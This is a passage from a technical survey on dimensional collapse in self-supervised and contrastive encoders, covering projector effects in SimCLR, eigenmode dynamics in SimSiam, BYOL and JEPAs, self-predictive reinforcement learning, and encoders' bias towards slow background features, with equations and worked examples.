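These results may not carry over to a working encoder because they assume linear layers, augmentation by added noise, and gradient descent without momentum or weight decay. Jing and colleagues expect strong augmentation to cause collapse in nonlinear networks too, but what counts as strong will depend on the shape of the data and the capacity of the network. The proof of alignment lets $X$ change as long as its eigenvalues stay positive, but it needs weights that grow without limit. Rescaling the embeddings to unit length removes the reason for that growth, since larger weights no longer change the loss.

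A less obvious assumption is that only one member of each pair is distorted. Many contrastive learners distort both copies, and the unrelated images as well. Two copies of one photograph then differ only in their distortions, while two unrelated photographs also differ in content, so on average the copies cannot differ more than the unrelated photographs do. The eigenvalue can still become negative, but only because $X$ gives extra weight to unrelated images that look alike.

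In theory, contrastive training can lose directions. To test whether it does in practice, Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive learner, for 100 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then computed the covariance of its 128-number embeddings on images held out from training, and found that some of the singular values had dropped to zero. SimCLR's embeddings have unit length, so confining them to a sphere did not prevent the loss. We can't tell from this measurement which mechanism caused it.

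Most users of SimCLR keep the encoder's output, which has 2,048 numbers. During training, a small extra network, the *projector*, turns these into the 128 numbers used to compute the loss, and users discard it afterward. When Jing and colleagues trained without a projector, the 2,048-number representation itself collapsed. A linear classifier on that representation labeled 51.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 61.1% when they trained with a linear projector and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear one.

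The theory of alignment suggests that a linear projector's rotation is redundant, because the encoder's last layer will rotate to fit whatever follows it. Only the projector's singular values would then matter, and many of those would decay anyway, so the designer can set them to zero from the start. This reasoning led to DirectCLR, which has no projector and computes the loss on a fixed subset of the 2,048 numbers. It reached 62.7%, slightly above the trained linear projector. A projector fixed as a rotation barely helped (52.2%), which is consistent with this reasoning because a rotation leaves every singular value at 1.

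The numbers outside DirectCLR's subset are useful too, because the encoder's shortcut connections carry trained features to them. A classifier that used only the subset scored 47.9%. Choosing a new random subset at every training step gave 43.0%, perhaps because the layers then have no fixed target to align with. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse.

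Whether a control agent measures distance before or after the projector matters. The evidence that a projector protects against collapse concerns the representation before it. An agent that takes its goal embeddings from after the projector, where the loss is applied, is using the kind of embedding that collapsed in SimCLR.

### Four causes of a collapsed spectrum

*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* approaches the problem from the other end. It starts from a direction $u$ in which the embeddings have almost no variance and asks where the variance could have gone. For two linear layers whose inputs have covariance $\Sigma$,

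$$\text{variance along } u = u^\top W_2W_1\,\Sigma\,W_1^\top W_2^\top u.$$

The account lists four causes of a small result.

1. The last layer's weights along $u$ have shrunk.
2. The last layer reads from directions to which the layer before it barely writes.
3. The two layers together read from directions in which their inputs hardly vary.
4. The inputs had already lost variance before they reached these layers.

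The spectrum of the embeddings alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. On this account, a collapsed output therefore doesn't imply that anything earlier has lost rank. This is an objection to WeRank, a 2024 method that constrains every layer of the network on the premise that collapse comes from low-rank weights in earlier layers.

This is correct for exact rank but weaker for near-losses of rank, which are what trained networks show. If the earlier layer passes on every direction it can output at a similar strength, the variance along $u$ can be small only if the last layer's weights are small or the inputs vary little. The second cause requires the earlier layer either to pass some direction on weakly or to have more outputs than inputs, so that some output directions stay empty. The first of these conditions is close to the cause WeRank proposes.

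The study's measurements are better evidence. It trained SimCLR with and without a projector on three image datasets. Without a projector, the spectrum of the encoder's last layer collapsed, while the previous layer's spectrum hardly changed. Also without a projector, keeping the rows of the last weight matrix perpendicular and of unit length raised accuracy on one dataset from 45.8% to 46.8%. Applying the constraint to the whole encoder instead, as WeRank does, lowered accuracy to 44.7%. On the other two datasets, most differences between the methods were well under one percentage point.

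These spectra only partly fit Jing and colleagues' second mechanism. If aligned layers grow together, a direction that is weak in the last layer should also be weak in the layer before it. The networks in the experiments have shortcut connections that carry features around individual layers, and neither theory includes them. The four causes also show where rank is lost, but not why training causes the loss, which the study leaves to future work.

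### States close in time

In contrastive goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, a related pair consists of two moments from the same trajectory. One network, $\phi(s,a)$, embeds the current state and action, and another, $\psi(g)$, embeds a goal. InfoNCE trains them to distinguish a state the agent reached later in that trajectory from states sampled elsewhere in its experience. The policy learns to choose actions for which $\phi(s,a)$ matches $\psi(g)$, so it needs no external reward.

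Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, used this approach to train simulated agents that stack up to eight cubes. They drew the gap between the two moments from a geometric distribution. With their discount factor of 0.99, the gap averages 100 steps.

Changes during the gap play the role of augmentation because they make the members of a related pair differ. Jing and colleagues did not prove that their equation applies to such pairs, so applying it here is an inference. It suggests that features that change quickly will get little weight, though the argument is less direct than the comparison with augmentation implies.

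Consider a feature with variance 1 whose values at the two moments have correlation $\rho$. The average squared difference is $2(1-\rho)$ for a related pair and 2 for an unrelated one. While the encoder still ignores the feature, and the feature is independent of everything else, the probabilities $\alpha$ don't depend on it. Its entry in $X$ is then proportional to

$$2 - 2(1-\rho) = 2\rho.$$

A fast feature has a small $\rho$, so its weight grows slowly. The weight shrinks from the start only if $\rho$ is negative, as it can be for a feature that oscillates. Noise on one side of a pair can exceed the variation in the data, but two moments from the same stream of experience differ more than unrelated moments, on average, only if they are negatively correlated.

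Suppose a block's position loses 0.1% of its correlation with each step, and a gripper's position loses 10%. Averaged over Park and colleagues' time gaps, $\rho$ is about 0.91 for the block and 0.08 for the gripper. At first, the block's weight would grow 11 times as fast as the gripper's. This does no harm if the task is only to place the block, but if the goal also specifies a gripper position, the latent distance may hardly reflect it.

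A feature with no correlation across the time gap has an entry of zero at first. Once the encoder gives it any weight, the loss concentrates on unrelated states that happen to have similar values of that feature. The first term of $X$ then falls, the entry turns negative, and the weight shrinks. Pure noise therefore tends to disappear, which is desirable, but a goal-relevant feature also tends to disappear if it changes too fast for its value at one moment to predict its value at the other. Which features are lost this way depends on the time gap, and experiments on slow features test this prediction in trained encoders.

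The inference carries over imperfectly to the agents people train. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the negative Euclidean distance between embeddings as its score, which is close to Jing and colleagues' score, but it has separate encoders for state–action pairs and for goals. Park and colleagues score pairs by an inner product. If the two encoders are linear and the score is an inner product, the early growth again depends on the correlation between present and future, so the order of the features should be the same. Deep nonlinear encoders might not follow that order.

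In *Direction-Conditioned Policies*, the goal encoder receives only coordinates that the designer selected, such as an object's position. If the designer leaves out a block's angle, the goal doesn't contain it even before training starts. The encoder can also give the angle little weight when it is included.

### Rank in contrastive goal-reaching agents

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly measured rank in contrastive goal-conditioned agents. The closest evidence is about how these agents' embeddings affect their behaviour.

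Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that trains towards a single goal without any reward from its environment. They prove, assuming that training aligns each state–action embedding with the average embedding of the states that follow, that the policy in effect collects a reward of $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$ at every state $s$ it visits. For unit vectors,

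$$\|\psi(s) - \psi(g)\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\psi(s)^\top\psi(g),$$

so a higher reward means a smaller latent distance to the goal.

They then tested what happens when a wrong state has the goal's embedding. In a maze of four rooms, they replaced the embeddings of a patch in one room with the goal's embedding. The agent visited that room much more often, and even on runs that reached the true goal, it frequently detoured through the patch. This is direct evidence that merged embeddings can mislead a reinforcement learner. However, the researchers merged the embeddings by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that contrastive training merges them.

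Bastankhah and colleagues also credit the agent's exploration to "low-rank representations", but they use the term differently, to mean that the agent has a vector for each state instead of a table with a separate score for every pair of state and goal. When they used such a table in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. The vectors help because updating one state's vector changes its similarity to every goal at once. The result doesn't show how many directions the vectors use.

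To compute intermediate goals, Park and colleagues assume that the embeddings are spread uniformly over the unit sphere, which would mean full rank and equal variance in every direction. They justify this by the part of InfoNCE that rewards spreading the embeddings out. The assumption cannot hold exactly for a smooth encoder if the state can be described with fewer numbers than the sphere has dimensions, although the variance could still be equal in all directions.

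Of the sizes tried in the embedding-size experiments on the eight-cube tower, only those of 256 or more ever succeeded, and going higher brought no consistent benefit. This could mean either that the task needs many directions or that a large embedding is easier to train even if most of its dimensions end up unused.

Researchers have measured effective rank in other reinforcement learners. *R2R2* (2026) reports that it fell during training in an agent that learns by predicting its own embeddings, on a simulated running task with 20 training updates for every step of experience. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) found that its baseline agents learned successfully at a comparatively low effective rank, and that when learning broke down, rank usually dropped sharply. In a contrastive agent, too, a sudden drop would probably be more informative than a low rank.

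## Why learners without negative examples lose rank

Non-contrastive learners train without negative examples, which are unrelated images whose embeddings a contrastive learner pushes apart. If a non-contrastive learner only predicts one embedding from another, it can reduce its loss to zero by giving every observation the same embedding. In practice, training often avoids this complete collapse, but the embeddings may still stop varying along some directions.

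### What a stop-gradient changes

The effect is easiest to see when the embedding is a single number. Suppose two related observations both have the embedding $z$, and the predictor multiplies its input by $p$. The loss is $\tfrac12(pz - z)^2$, and gradient descent changes the embedding at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -(1-p)^2 z.$$

Unless $p$ is exactly 1, $z$ shrinks towards zero, because shrinking the prediction and its target together reduces the error. With a stop-gradient, only the prediction can move. The rate becomes

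$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,z,$$

and $z$ grows whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1.

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, derive both equations for every direction of a linear network. They set the predictor directly from the embeddings, so that $p$ rises with the variance along a direction and growth stops when $p$ reaches 1. This idealised case leaves out weight decay, the steady shrinking of all weights that most training includes, and no direction shrinks to zero. But a direction with $p = 0.01$ grows about 25 times more slowly than one with $p = 0.5$, so it may still be weak when training ends.

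Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved that linear networks collapse completely without a stop-gradient, under some assumptions about the data and the course of training. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, removed those assumptions. LeWM has no stop-gradient either. The proof doesn't cover LeWM, because its networks are nonlinear and its predictor also receives actions, but the result suggests that LeWM relies entirely on its Gaussian penalty to prevent collapse.

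Ponce and colleagues also proved that training with a stop-gradient doesn't, in general, minimise the original loss or any other smooth function, so a low prediction loss is weak evidence that the embeddings are good. When they trained a video encoder this way for 300,000 steps, the loss reached its lowest value early and the weights never settled. The encoder's accuracy at recognising actions rose at first, then fell late in training.

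### One eigenmode at a time

Tian and colleagues studied what happens in SimSiam and BYOL when gradient descent trains the predictor as well. Both learners encode two distorted copies of a photograph and predict one embedding from the other. SimSiam uses the same encoder for both copies. BYOL computes the target with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights.

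They assume a linear encoder, a symmetric linear predictor, and data with variance 1 in every direction. The distortions add noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the target encoder's weights are $\tau$ times the trained encoder's, with $\tau = 1$ for SimSiam. If a further condition on the training settings holds, the predictor's eigenvectors gradually align with those of the embeddings' correlation matrix, which here is also their covariance matrix. Each shared eigenvector then evolves separately from the others, as an *eigenmode* described by two numbers. One is $s_j$, the variance of the embeddings along the eigenvector, and the other is $p_j$, the factor by which the predictor multiplies that direction:

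$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = \alpha_p s_j\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p_j\big] - \eta p_j,$$

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} = 2p_js_j\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p_j\big] - 2\eta s_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. From the second equation, the variance grows only while

$$\tau p_j > (1+\sigma^2)p_j^2 + \eta.$$

If $p_j$ is too small, weight decay dominates. The squared term dominates when $p_j$ is too large, because the predictor then overshoots its target and the encoder shrinks to compensate.

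Weight decay also makes the network forget its starting weights, so that $s_j$ approaches $p_j^2/\alpha_p$. Once it gets there, $p_j$ follows a single equation,

$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = p_j^2\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p_j\big] - \eta p_j,$$

which comes to rest at zero or at

$$p_\pm = \frac{\tau}{2(1+\sigma^2)}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - \frac{4\eta(1+\sigma^2)}{\tau^2}}\right).$$

With $\tau$ held fixed, a mode that starts above $p_-$ converges to $p_+$, while one that starts below $p_-$ decays to zero. If $\eta$ exceeds $\tau^2/(4(1+\sigma^2))$, zero is the only fixed point and every mode decays to it.

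Take a block whose position and angle each have their own mode, with $\tau = \alpha_p = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.08$. Then $p_- = 0.1$ and $p_+ = 0.4$. Suppose random starting weights give position a factor of 0.15 and angle a factor of 0.05.

| $t$ | $p$ for position | $p$ for angle | Angle's share of the average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.019 | 0.3% |
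| 40 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

With these settings, the encoder's weight on each feature equals $p$. At about $t = 22$, the angle's weight falls below 0.05 times the position's, the ratio at which the planner in the earlier example began to prefer the wrong state. The data and the noise are alike for both features, so only the starting weights determine which one remains.

With the same weight decay, every mode shrinks to zero once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 2.125, whatever the starting weights. If the distortions affect only the angle and neither network initially mixes the two features, only the angle is lost. In the contrastive case, a weight shrank when copies of an image differed more than unrelated images did. Here the cut-off also depends on weight decay, and at $\eta = 0.2$ a noise variance just over 0.25 is enough to make every mode shrink to zero.

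Ponce and colleagues found a matching threshold for a single input feature, without requiring the feature to have variance 1. If $v$ is the variance of the feature in one view and $c$ is its covariance between the two views, a non-zero solution exists only if

$$c^2 \geq 4\eta v.$$

Without noise, $c = v$, so the feature's variance must be at least $4\eta$. A feature that barely changes the input, such as the rotation of a very small block, could fail this test even though nothing obscures it.

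Meeting the threshold still doesn't guarantee that training reaches a non-zero solution. Ponce and colleagues ran 10,000 trials from random starting points and reached one in 82.0% of them with a stop-gradient and in 92.8% with a moving average, while the rest ended at zero. These rates presumably cover only settings that allow a non-zero solution, since fewer than half of random draws from the stated ranges allow one. They also proved that, with several input features, the non-collapsed solutions are generally stable, so training that starts close to one will stay close. The proof doesn't show that training from an arbitrary starting point will reach one.

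### Eigenmodes in trained networks

Tian and colleagues looked for these dynamics in BYOL by training an 18-layer image network on photographs for 100 epochs. Some eigenvalues of the embeddings grew while others shrank towards zero, and the predictor's eigenvectors gradually aligned with those of the embeddings. The predictor also became nearly symmetric without being constrained to.

They then set the predictor's factors directly instead of training it. This method, DirectPred, uses $p_j = \sqrt{s_j}$ and reached 76.8% accuracy on the same photographs. Adding a small amount to every factor raised accuracy to 77.9%. When they instead subtracted 0.1 from each $s_j$ first, so that weak modes got a factor of zero, average accuracy fell to about 47%. These results support the claim that a weak mode needs a large enough predictor factor to recover, though classification accuracy is only indirect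 evidence about individual modes.

Turning off weight decay is not an obvious remedy, since accuracy with a trained linear predictor was 74.5% with weight decay and 70.6% without it. In the theory, weight decay removes some modes but also ties the encoder to the predictor, so the variance of the surviving modes depends on the data and the noise instead of the starting weights.

### An optimal predictor in reinforcement learning

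In reinforcement learning, the related observations are usually successive states. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an encoder that learns by predicting its own next embedding. They consider a finite set of states and collect the embeddings in a matrix $\Phi$, with one row per state and $k$ columns. The policy is fixed, and the predictor is the best possible linear one at every moment. With a stop-gradient and very small steps,

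$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big) = 0.$$

The proof uses the fact that the errors of a least-squares linear prediction are uncorrelated with its inputs. The encoder's update is computed from those errors, so it is perpendicular to the current columns of $\Phi$. The columns can rotate, but their lengths and the angles between them stay the same, so two columns that start out different cannot become identical.

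Tian and colleagues' equations are consistent with this result. Without weight decay, the change in $s_j$ equals the change in $p_j^2$ divided by $\alpha_p$, so a predictor that learns infinitely fast leaves every variance at its initial value. This prevents collapse but also stops weak directions from growing. Tian and colleagues use this lack of growth to explain why BYOL reached only 32% to 41% accuracy when they repeatedly replaced its linear predictor with the optimal one, compared with 74% to 75% when gradient descent trained the predictor.

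**What the columns turn towards.** Let $T$ be the transition matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Tang and colleagues assume that it is symmetric, so a move is as likely as its reverse, that training samples all states equally often, and that the columns start out perpendicular with unit length. Learning then never decreases

$$f(\Phi) = \|\Phi^\top T\,\Phi\|^2,$$

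the sum of the squared entries of that matrix. This quantity is largest when the columns span the $k$ eigenvectors of $T$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. These are the patterns across states that are easiest to predict one step ahead.

For example, a block that can be in any of ten cells in a row, at either of two angles, has 20 possible states. At each step, the block moves left with probability 1/4, moves right with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays put. It also stays put if a wall blocks its move. Independently, its angle flips with probability 0.3. The largest eigenvalues of $T$ are as follows.

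| Order | Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing (it is constant) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.98, 0.90, 0.79, 0.65, 0.50 | position |
| 7 | 0.40 | angle |

If learning reaches the maximum, an embedding with six dimensions contains five different functions of the position and nothing about the angle. $\Phi^\top\Phi$ still has full rank, and every cell has its own embedding. But the two goals "cell 3, first angle" and "cell 3, second angle" have the same embedding, so neither a planner nor a reinforcement learner using latent distance could tell them apart. One more dimension would fix this, but a designer who looked only at the rank would have no reason to add it. An angle that flipped less often would also fix it, since its eigenvalue would be larger.

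The first row of the table also limits the guarantee against collapse. As *R2R2* notes, a transition matrix always has the eigenvalue 1, and its eigenvector can be constant across states. The corresponding coordinate of the embedding is then the same in every state and adds nothing to any latent distance. Tang and colleagues' theorem counts this coordinate because $\Phi^\top\Phi$ doesn't subtract the mean. The covariance matrix $C$ does, so it would have rank five in this example. With $k = 1$, the only coordinate can become constant, which is complete collapse even though $\Phi^\top\Phi$ hasn't changed.

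Learning doesn't always reach the maximum. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example in which learning from some starting points never reaches the leading eigenvector. Symmetry is also unrealistic for many control tasks, since an agent that can push a block into a corner may be unable to pull it out. In simulations with non-symmetric transitions, $f$ usually rose well above its starting value but sometimes fell along the way. In a three-state example they built to be difficult, $f$ hardly rose.

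Tang and colleagues tested the conservation result on 100 randomly generated problems with two-dimensional embeddings. They started with perpendicular columns and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which should stay near zero. It did when they used both the stop-gradient and the optimal predictor. The columns began to line up when they let gradients flow into the target, and also when they kept the stop-gradient but added random noise to the optimal predictor at each step. More noise made the columns line up more.

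Larger learning rates had a similar effect even with an exact predictor, but in that case no direction shrinks. Each update is perpendicular to the columns, so a step of finite size can only add to $\Phi^\top\Phi$. The columns line up because some directions grow faster than others, which lowers the effective rank but leaves the weak directions recoverable in principle. With a noisy predictor, directions can shrink because the predictor's errors are correlated with the embeddings.

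These results describe what an agent's encoder learns, not how the agent behaves. Adding this kind of prediction to a reinforcement learner improved its performance on most of a suite of 30 simulated three-dimensional tasks. The learner's reward came from the tasks themselves, so the experiment shows that such embeddings can be useful inputs to a policy, but doesn't test whether distances between them make good rewards.

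### Networks too small for their data

The linear theories use a mode's starting weights and the training settings to predict what happens to it, but they don't explain why the same recipe works in one network and fails in another. Li and colleagues trained SimSiam with several image networks on ImageNet and found that a linear classifier on the embeddings scored 68.1% with a 50-layer network but only 30.0% with an 18-layer one. BYOL, which uses the same loss, had no such drop, so the drop wasn't simply due to the smaller network being unable to learn the task.

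Li and colleagues trained the 18-layer network on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps, to separate the effect of network size from that of data difficulty. They scored each encoder by whether images with similar embeddings belonged to the same class. The score peaked at 5% of the data and then fell, even though more data normally helps. The encoder trained on 1% showed no collapse, the one trained on 5% showed a little, and those trained on 10% or more all collapsed heavily. The score for a 34-layer network peaked at 10% of the data.

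Width mattered more than depth. The 34-layer network had nearly twice as many parameters as the 18-layer one but scored only 16.8% on the full data. A 26-layer network with wider layers scored 61.7% with fewer parameters than the 34-layer one. Li and colleagues suggest that each additional narrow layer can lose more information, which would explain why extra depth hurts performance.

The training loss did not reveal this collapse. Across 22 encoders, the loss explained 6% of the variation in classification accuracy, a measure of collapse based on the singular values explained 21%, and the two together explained 95%. A low loss can mean either that the encoder predicts well or that its embeddings contain little left to predict, and the measure of collapse helps distinguish these cases.

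*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers a possible reason why capacity matters. In the model, images and class labels both have trainable embeddings, and training pulls each image towards its label. The classes stay apart if every image can fit its label, but if a small fraction cannot, because of wrong labels or too little network capacity, those images slowly pull the classes together. Accuracy therefore rises quickly and declines much later, while the loss keeps falling. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. For the digits, a stop-gradient with a linear projection kept the labels apart over 200 epochs.

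The model doesn't fully account for Li and colleagues' results, since SimSiam lost directions despite having a stop-gradient. LeWM's encoder is small too, but LeWM uses a penalty instead of a stop-gradient, so neither study shows how much capacity LeWM's encoder needs.

### Driving force against decay

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, extend the eigenmode analysis to JEPAs that predict the embedding of a whole input from a partly masked copy. They ask whether a small amount of variance in a given direction will grow or disappear when the encoder is close to complete collapse. The answer depends on the ratio

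$$\mu = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma_{\text{decay}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the force with which the target pulls the embedding outwards, and $\sigma_{\text{decay}}$ is the force with which the predictor's own output pulls it back. Without weight decay, the mode grows if $\mu > 1$ and dies if $\mu < 1$.

In Tian and colleagues' notation with $\tau = 1$, the driving force is $p$ and the decay is $(1+\sigma^2)p^2$, so their ratio is $\mu = 1/((1+\sigma^2)p)$. Doubling the predictor's weights therefore halves $\mu$. Weight decay of strength $\eta$ raises the threshold for survival from $\mu = 1$ to $\mu = 1 + \eta/\sigma_{\text{decay}}$. In the block example, the position survives because it starts with $\mu = 3.3$ and its threshold is 2.8. The angle starts with $\mu = 10$ but does not survive, because its decay term is so small that weight decay dominates and raises its threshold to 17.

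The number of modes above the threshold limits how many directions can grow out of the collapsed state. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared this limit with the effective rank of the embeddings in more than 800 configurations of a JEPA with a linear encoder, trained on three tabular datasets. The correlation was 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third, where several of the largest eigenvalues were nearly equal, which makes the modes hard to distinguish using the theory.

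They also varied the size of the predictor's starting weights. The results below are averages over the three datasets for inputs with little masking, with accuracy rescaled within each dataset.

| Predictor's starting weights | Final effective rank | Final loss | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.3 | 0.098 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 14.3 | 0.069 | 0.79 |
| Large | 5.9 | 0.031 | 0.59 |

Here the embeddings with the lowest loss were the worst, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments loss alone was only weakly related to accuracy. Heavier masking also tended to lower the rank, because it weakens the relation between the masked input and its target.

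Tian and colleagues found that a moving-average target that changes slowly can keep more modes below the threshold. De Melo Costa and colleagues drop the assumption that the target's weights stay proportional to the encoder's, and find that in the standard case the moving average changes only how fast a mode grows or dies. In both accounts, a slow target cannot keep every mode from dying. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes a JEPA for text whose embeddings became concentrated in a few dimensions despite a stop-gradient and a moving average. Neither device constrains the variance of the embeddings, so a target can lose information even if it changes slowly.

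To keep the decay force small at the start, De Melo Costa and colleagues designed a predictor that begins close to the identity, passing its input through almost unchanged. On ImageNet, this raised the effective rank from 107 to 189 and accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%. The predictor also had to keep learning. When they froze it at its starting weights, the embeddings collapsed and the whole gain disappeared.

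The proofs apply to linear networks near the collapsed state, and the quantitative test of rank used only tables. None of the experiments involved an agent. If a world model such as LeWM is missing a feature, the theory mainly suggests checking the predictor's starting weights and the weight decay as well as the anti-collapse penalty. The balance between the penalty and the prediction loss also matters. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, one encoder trained with LeWM's penalty, SIGReg, still settled at a low effective rank, apparently because the matching loss's gradient overwhelmed the penalty's.

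### Rank and returns in iQRL

Scannell and colleagues' iQRL study is one of the few to measure both rank and task performance in a reinforcement learner of this kind. The encoder learns by predicting its own embeddings up to five steps ahead, with a moving-average target. The policy then learns from these embeddings and the task's true reward. The inputs are measurements of a simulated body, such as joint positions, rather than images.

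They doubt that low rank always harms control because designers often want the encoder to produce a compact description of the state, as long as it keeps the information needed to predict future states and their values. They nevertheless designed iQRL to prevent dimensional collapse by *quantising* the embeddings. Each number passes through a function that limits its range and is then rounded to one of a few levels. In the usual setting, each of the 512 dimensions consists of two such numbers with eight levels each, which gives 64 possible codes per dimension.

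Scannell and colleagues compared agents with and without quantisation on four tasks, starting from encoders with full rank. With quantisation, the rank stayed close to its maximum. Without it, the rank fell in all four tasks. In three of them the agent also learned more slowly, and in one of these, Dog Run, which has a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions, it failed to learn the task at all. In the fourth, the loss of rank did no visible harm. Also training the encoder to predict rewards did not preserve the rank without quantisation.

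This fits the view that low rank does more damage in complex tasks, but it doesn't show that low rank caused the failures. Quantisation also bounds the embeddings and may make them easier to predict, and either effect could help an agent learn. It can also raise the measured rank without adding information. If all the embeddings lie on a line, rounding each coordinate separately turns the line into a staircase, whose points can span many dimensions even though a single number still determines each point.

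The experiment also doesn't show how quantisation would affect an agent whose reward is a latent distance. Rounding gives two states the same embedding when the difference between them is too small to cross a boundary between levels. If a small change in a block's angle crosses no boundary, the distance to the goal stays the same, however high the rank.

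## Which features disappear first

Losing a feature harms an agent only if its goals depend on that feature, so it matters which features training drops. Encoders trained on image sequences tend to keep features that change slowly or not at all and drop those that change quickly. This tendency suits control poorly, because an agent's task is usually to change something in the scene, while the table, lighting and camera stay fixed.

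### Slow features

Let $f_t$ be the value of a feature at step $t$. Its speed can be measured by its average squared change over one step, relative to its variance in the whole data set:

$$\Delta(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{t+1}-f_t)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = 2(1-\rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive values. A *slow feature* has a $\Delta$ close to 0, while noise redrawn at every step has a $\Delta$ of 2. The extreme case is a feature that stays fixed within an episode, meaning one continuous recording, but differs between episodes. The colour of the table is such a feature if the recordings come from many kitchens. Its $\Delta$ is 0, however much the tables differ.

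Suppose a JEPA's encoder outputs only a description of the table, which stays the same throughout an episode. The next embedding then equals the present one, so a predictor that copies its input makes no error. Embeddings from different episodes still differ because the tables do, which satisfies a spread penalty computed over many episodes. Both parts of the loss can therefore be as low as possible even though the embedding contains nothing about the block.

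Encoding the block's position leads to more prediction error than encoding the table's colour if the predictor has to guess how the block will move. For a Gaussian feature recorded in a coordinate of variance 1, the smallest possible prediction error is $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.95$, this is about 0.10 for the position, compared with zero for the table's colour. The penalty also favours many uncorrelated coordinates. A second coordinate based on the square of the position would add an error of about 0.19, whereas one based on any function of the table's colour would add none, because it would be as constant as the colour itself.

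*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. For any distribution of individual embeddings that minimizes a penalty, some encoder produces that distribution from the background alone, with zero prediction error. The proof maps the background to a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, then maps that number to the desired distribution. This requires backgrounds that vary continuously, but if there are a great many distinct backgrounds, a batch is too small to reveal the difference. The construction fails if every episode has the same background.

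The theorem shows that such an encoder can minimize the loss, but not that it has a lower loss than other encoders. If the present state and the action fully determine a robot arm's next position, encoding the arm also adds nothing to the loss. Whether the encoder learns the arm or the background then depends on the course of training. Zhang and colleagues did fifteen training runs with penalties of different strengths, and in all of them the encoder learned the background.

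In those runs, differences within an episode made up only about 1% of the embeddings' variance. The average squared distance between two frames from the same episode was therefore about a hundredth of that between two frames picked at random. A planner usually compares a state with a goal from the same scene, so the background they share cancels out. Shrinking all the remaining distances equally wouldn't change which plan ends closest to the goal, but the predictor's errors may not shrink with them.

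A high effective rank doesn't rule out the problem. Zhang and colleagues also trained world models on DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings whose scenes change from episode to episode. SIGReg kept the effective rank high, but without a further training signal, the models' plans followed the expert's path barely better than doing nothing.

### The moving dot

Sobal and colleagues demonstrated this bias with a dot moving in a square in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). Each episode had 17 frames, and the predictor received the dot's movements as actions. They trained one JEPA with VICReg, which uses variance and covariance penalties, and another with SimCLR's contrastive loss. They then tested how well a linear probe could recover the dot's position from the predicted embeddings.

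Sobal and colleagues covered the background with either random pixels or small photographs. When the background changed at every frame, both encoders still located the dot. When it stayed fixed within each episode, both failed, even though the training settings had been tuned separately for each type and brightness of noise. A third encoder, trained to reconstruct the images, still located the dot unless the fixed noise was much brighter than the dot, so the position was recoverable from the images.

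An encoder that copies fixed Gaussian noise into its embedding brings VICReg's prediction, variance and covariance losses to zero. The same encoder also does well on SimCLR's objective, because related embeddings match exactly and unrelated ones spread out. Noise that changes at every frame doesn't allow this solution, because its next value can't be predicted.

An ordinary object can have the same effect as the noise. In another experiment, each image contained one dot that stayed still, one that the actions moved and one that moved at random. The table gives the probes' root-mean-square errors in a square of side 1. Always guessing the centre gives an error of about 0.3.

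| Encoder | Stationary dot | Controlled dot | Random dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| SimCLR | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| Untrained | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.278 |

VICReg training made the controlled dot harder to locate than it was in an untrained network. The embedding had 512 numbers and each dot needs only two, so lack of space can't explain this. The controlled dot is the only one an agent could be asked to move.

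### Contrasting frames from the same episode

In SimCLR's loss, the unrelated images come from other episodes, so a background that stays fixed within each episode makes them easy to tell apart. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, instead took the unrelated images from other moments of the same episode. All the images in a comparison then share the background, so recording it no longer lowers the loss.

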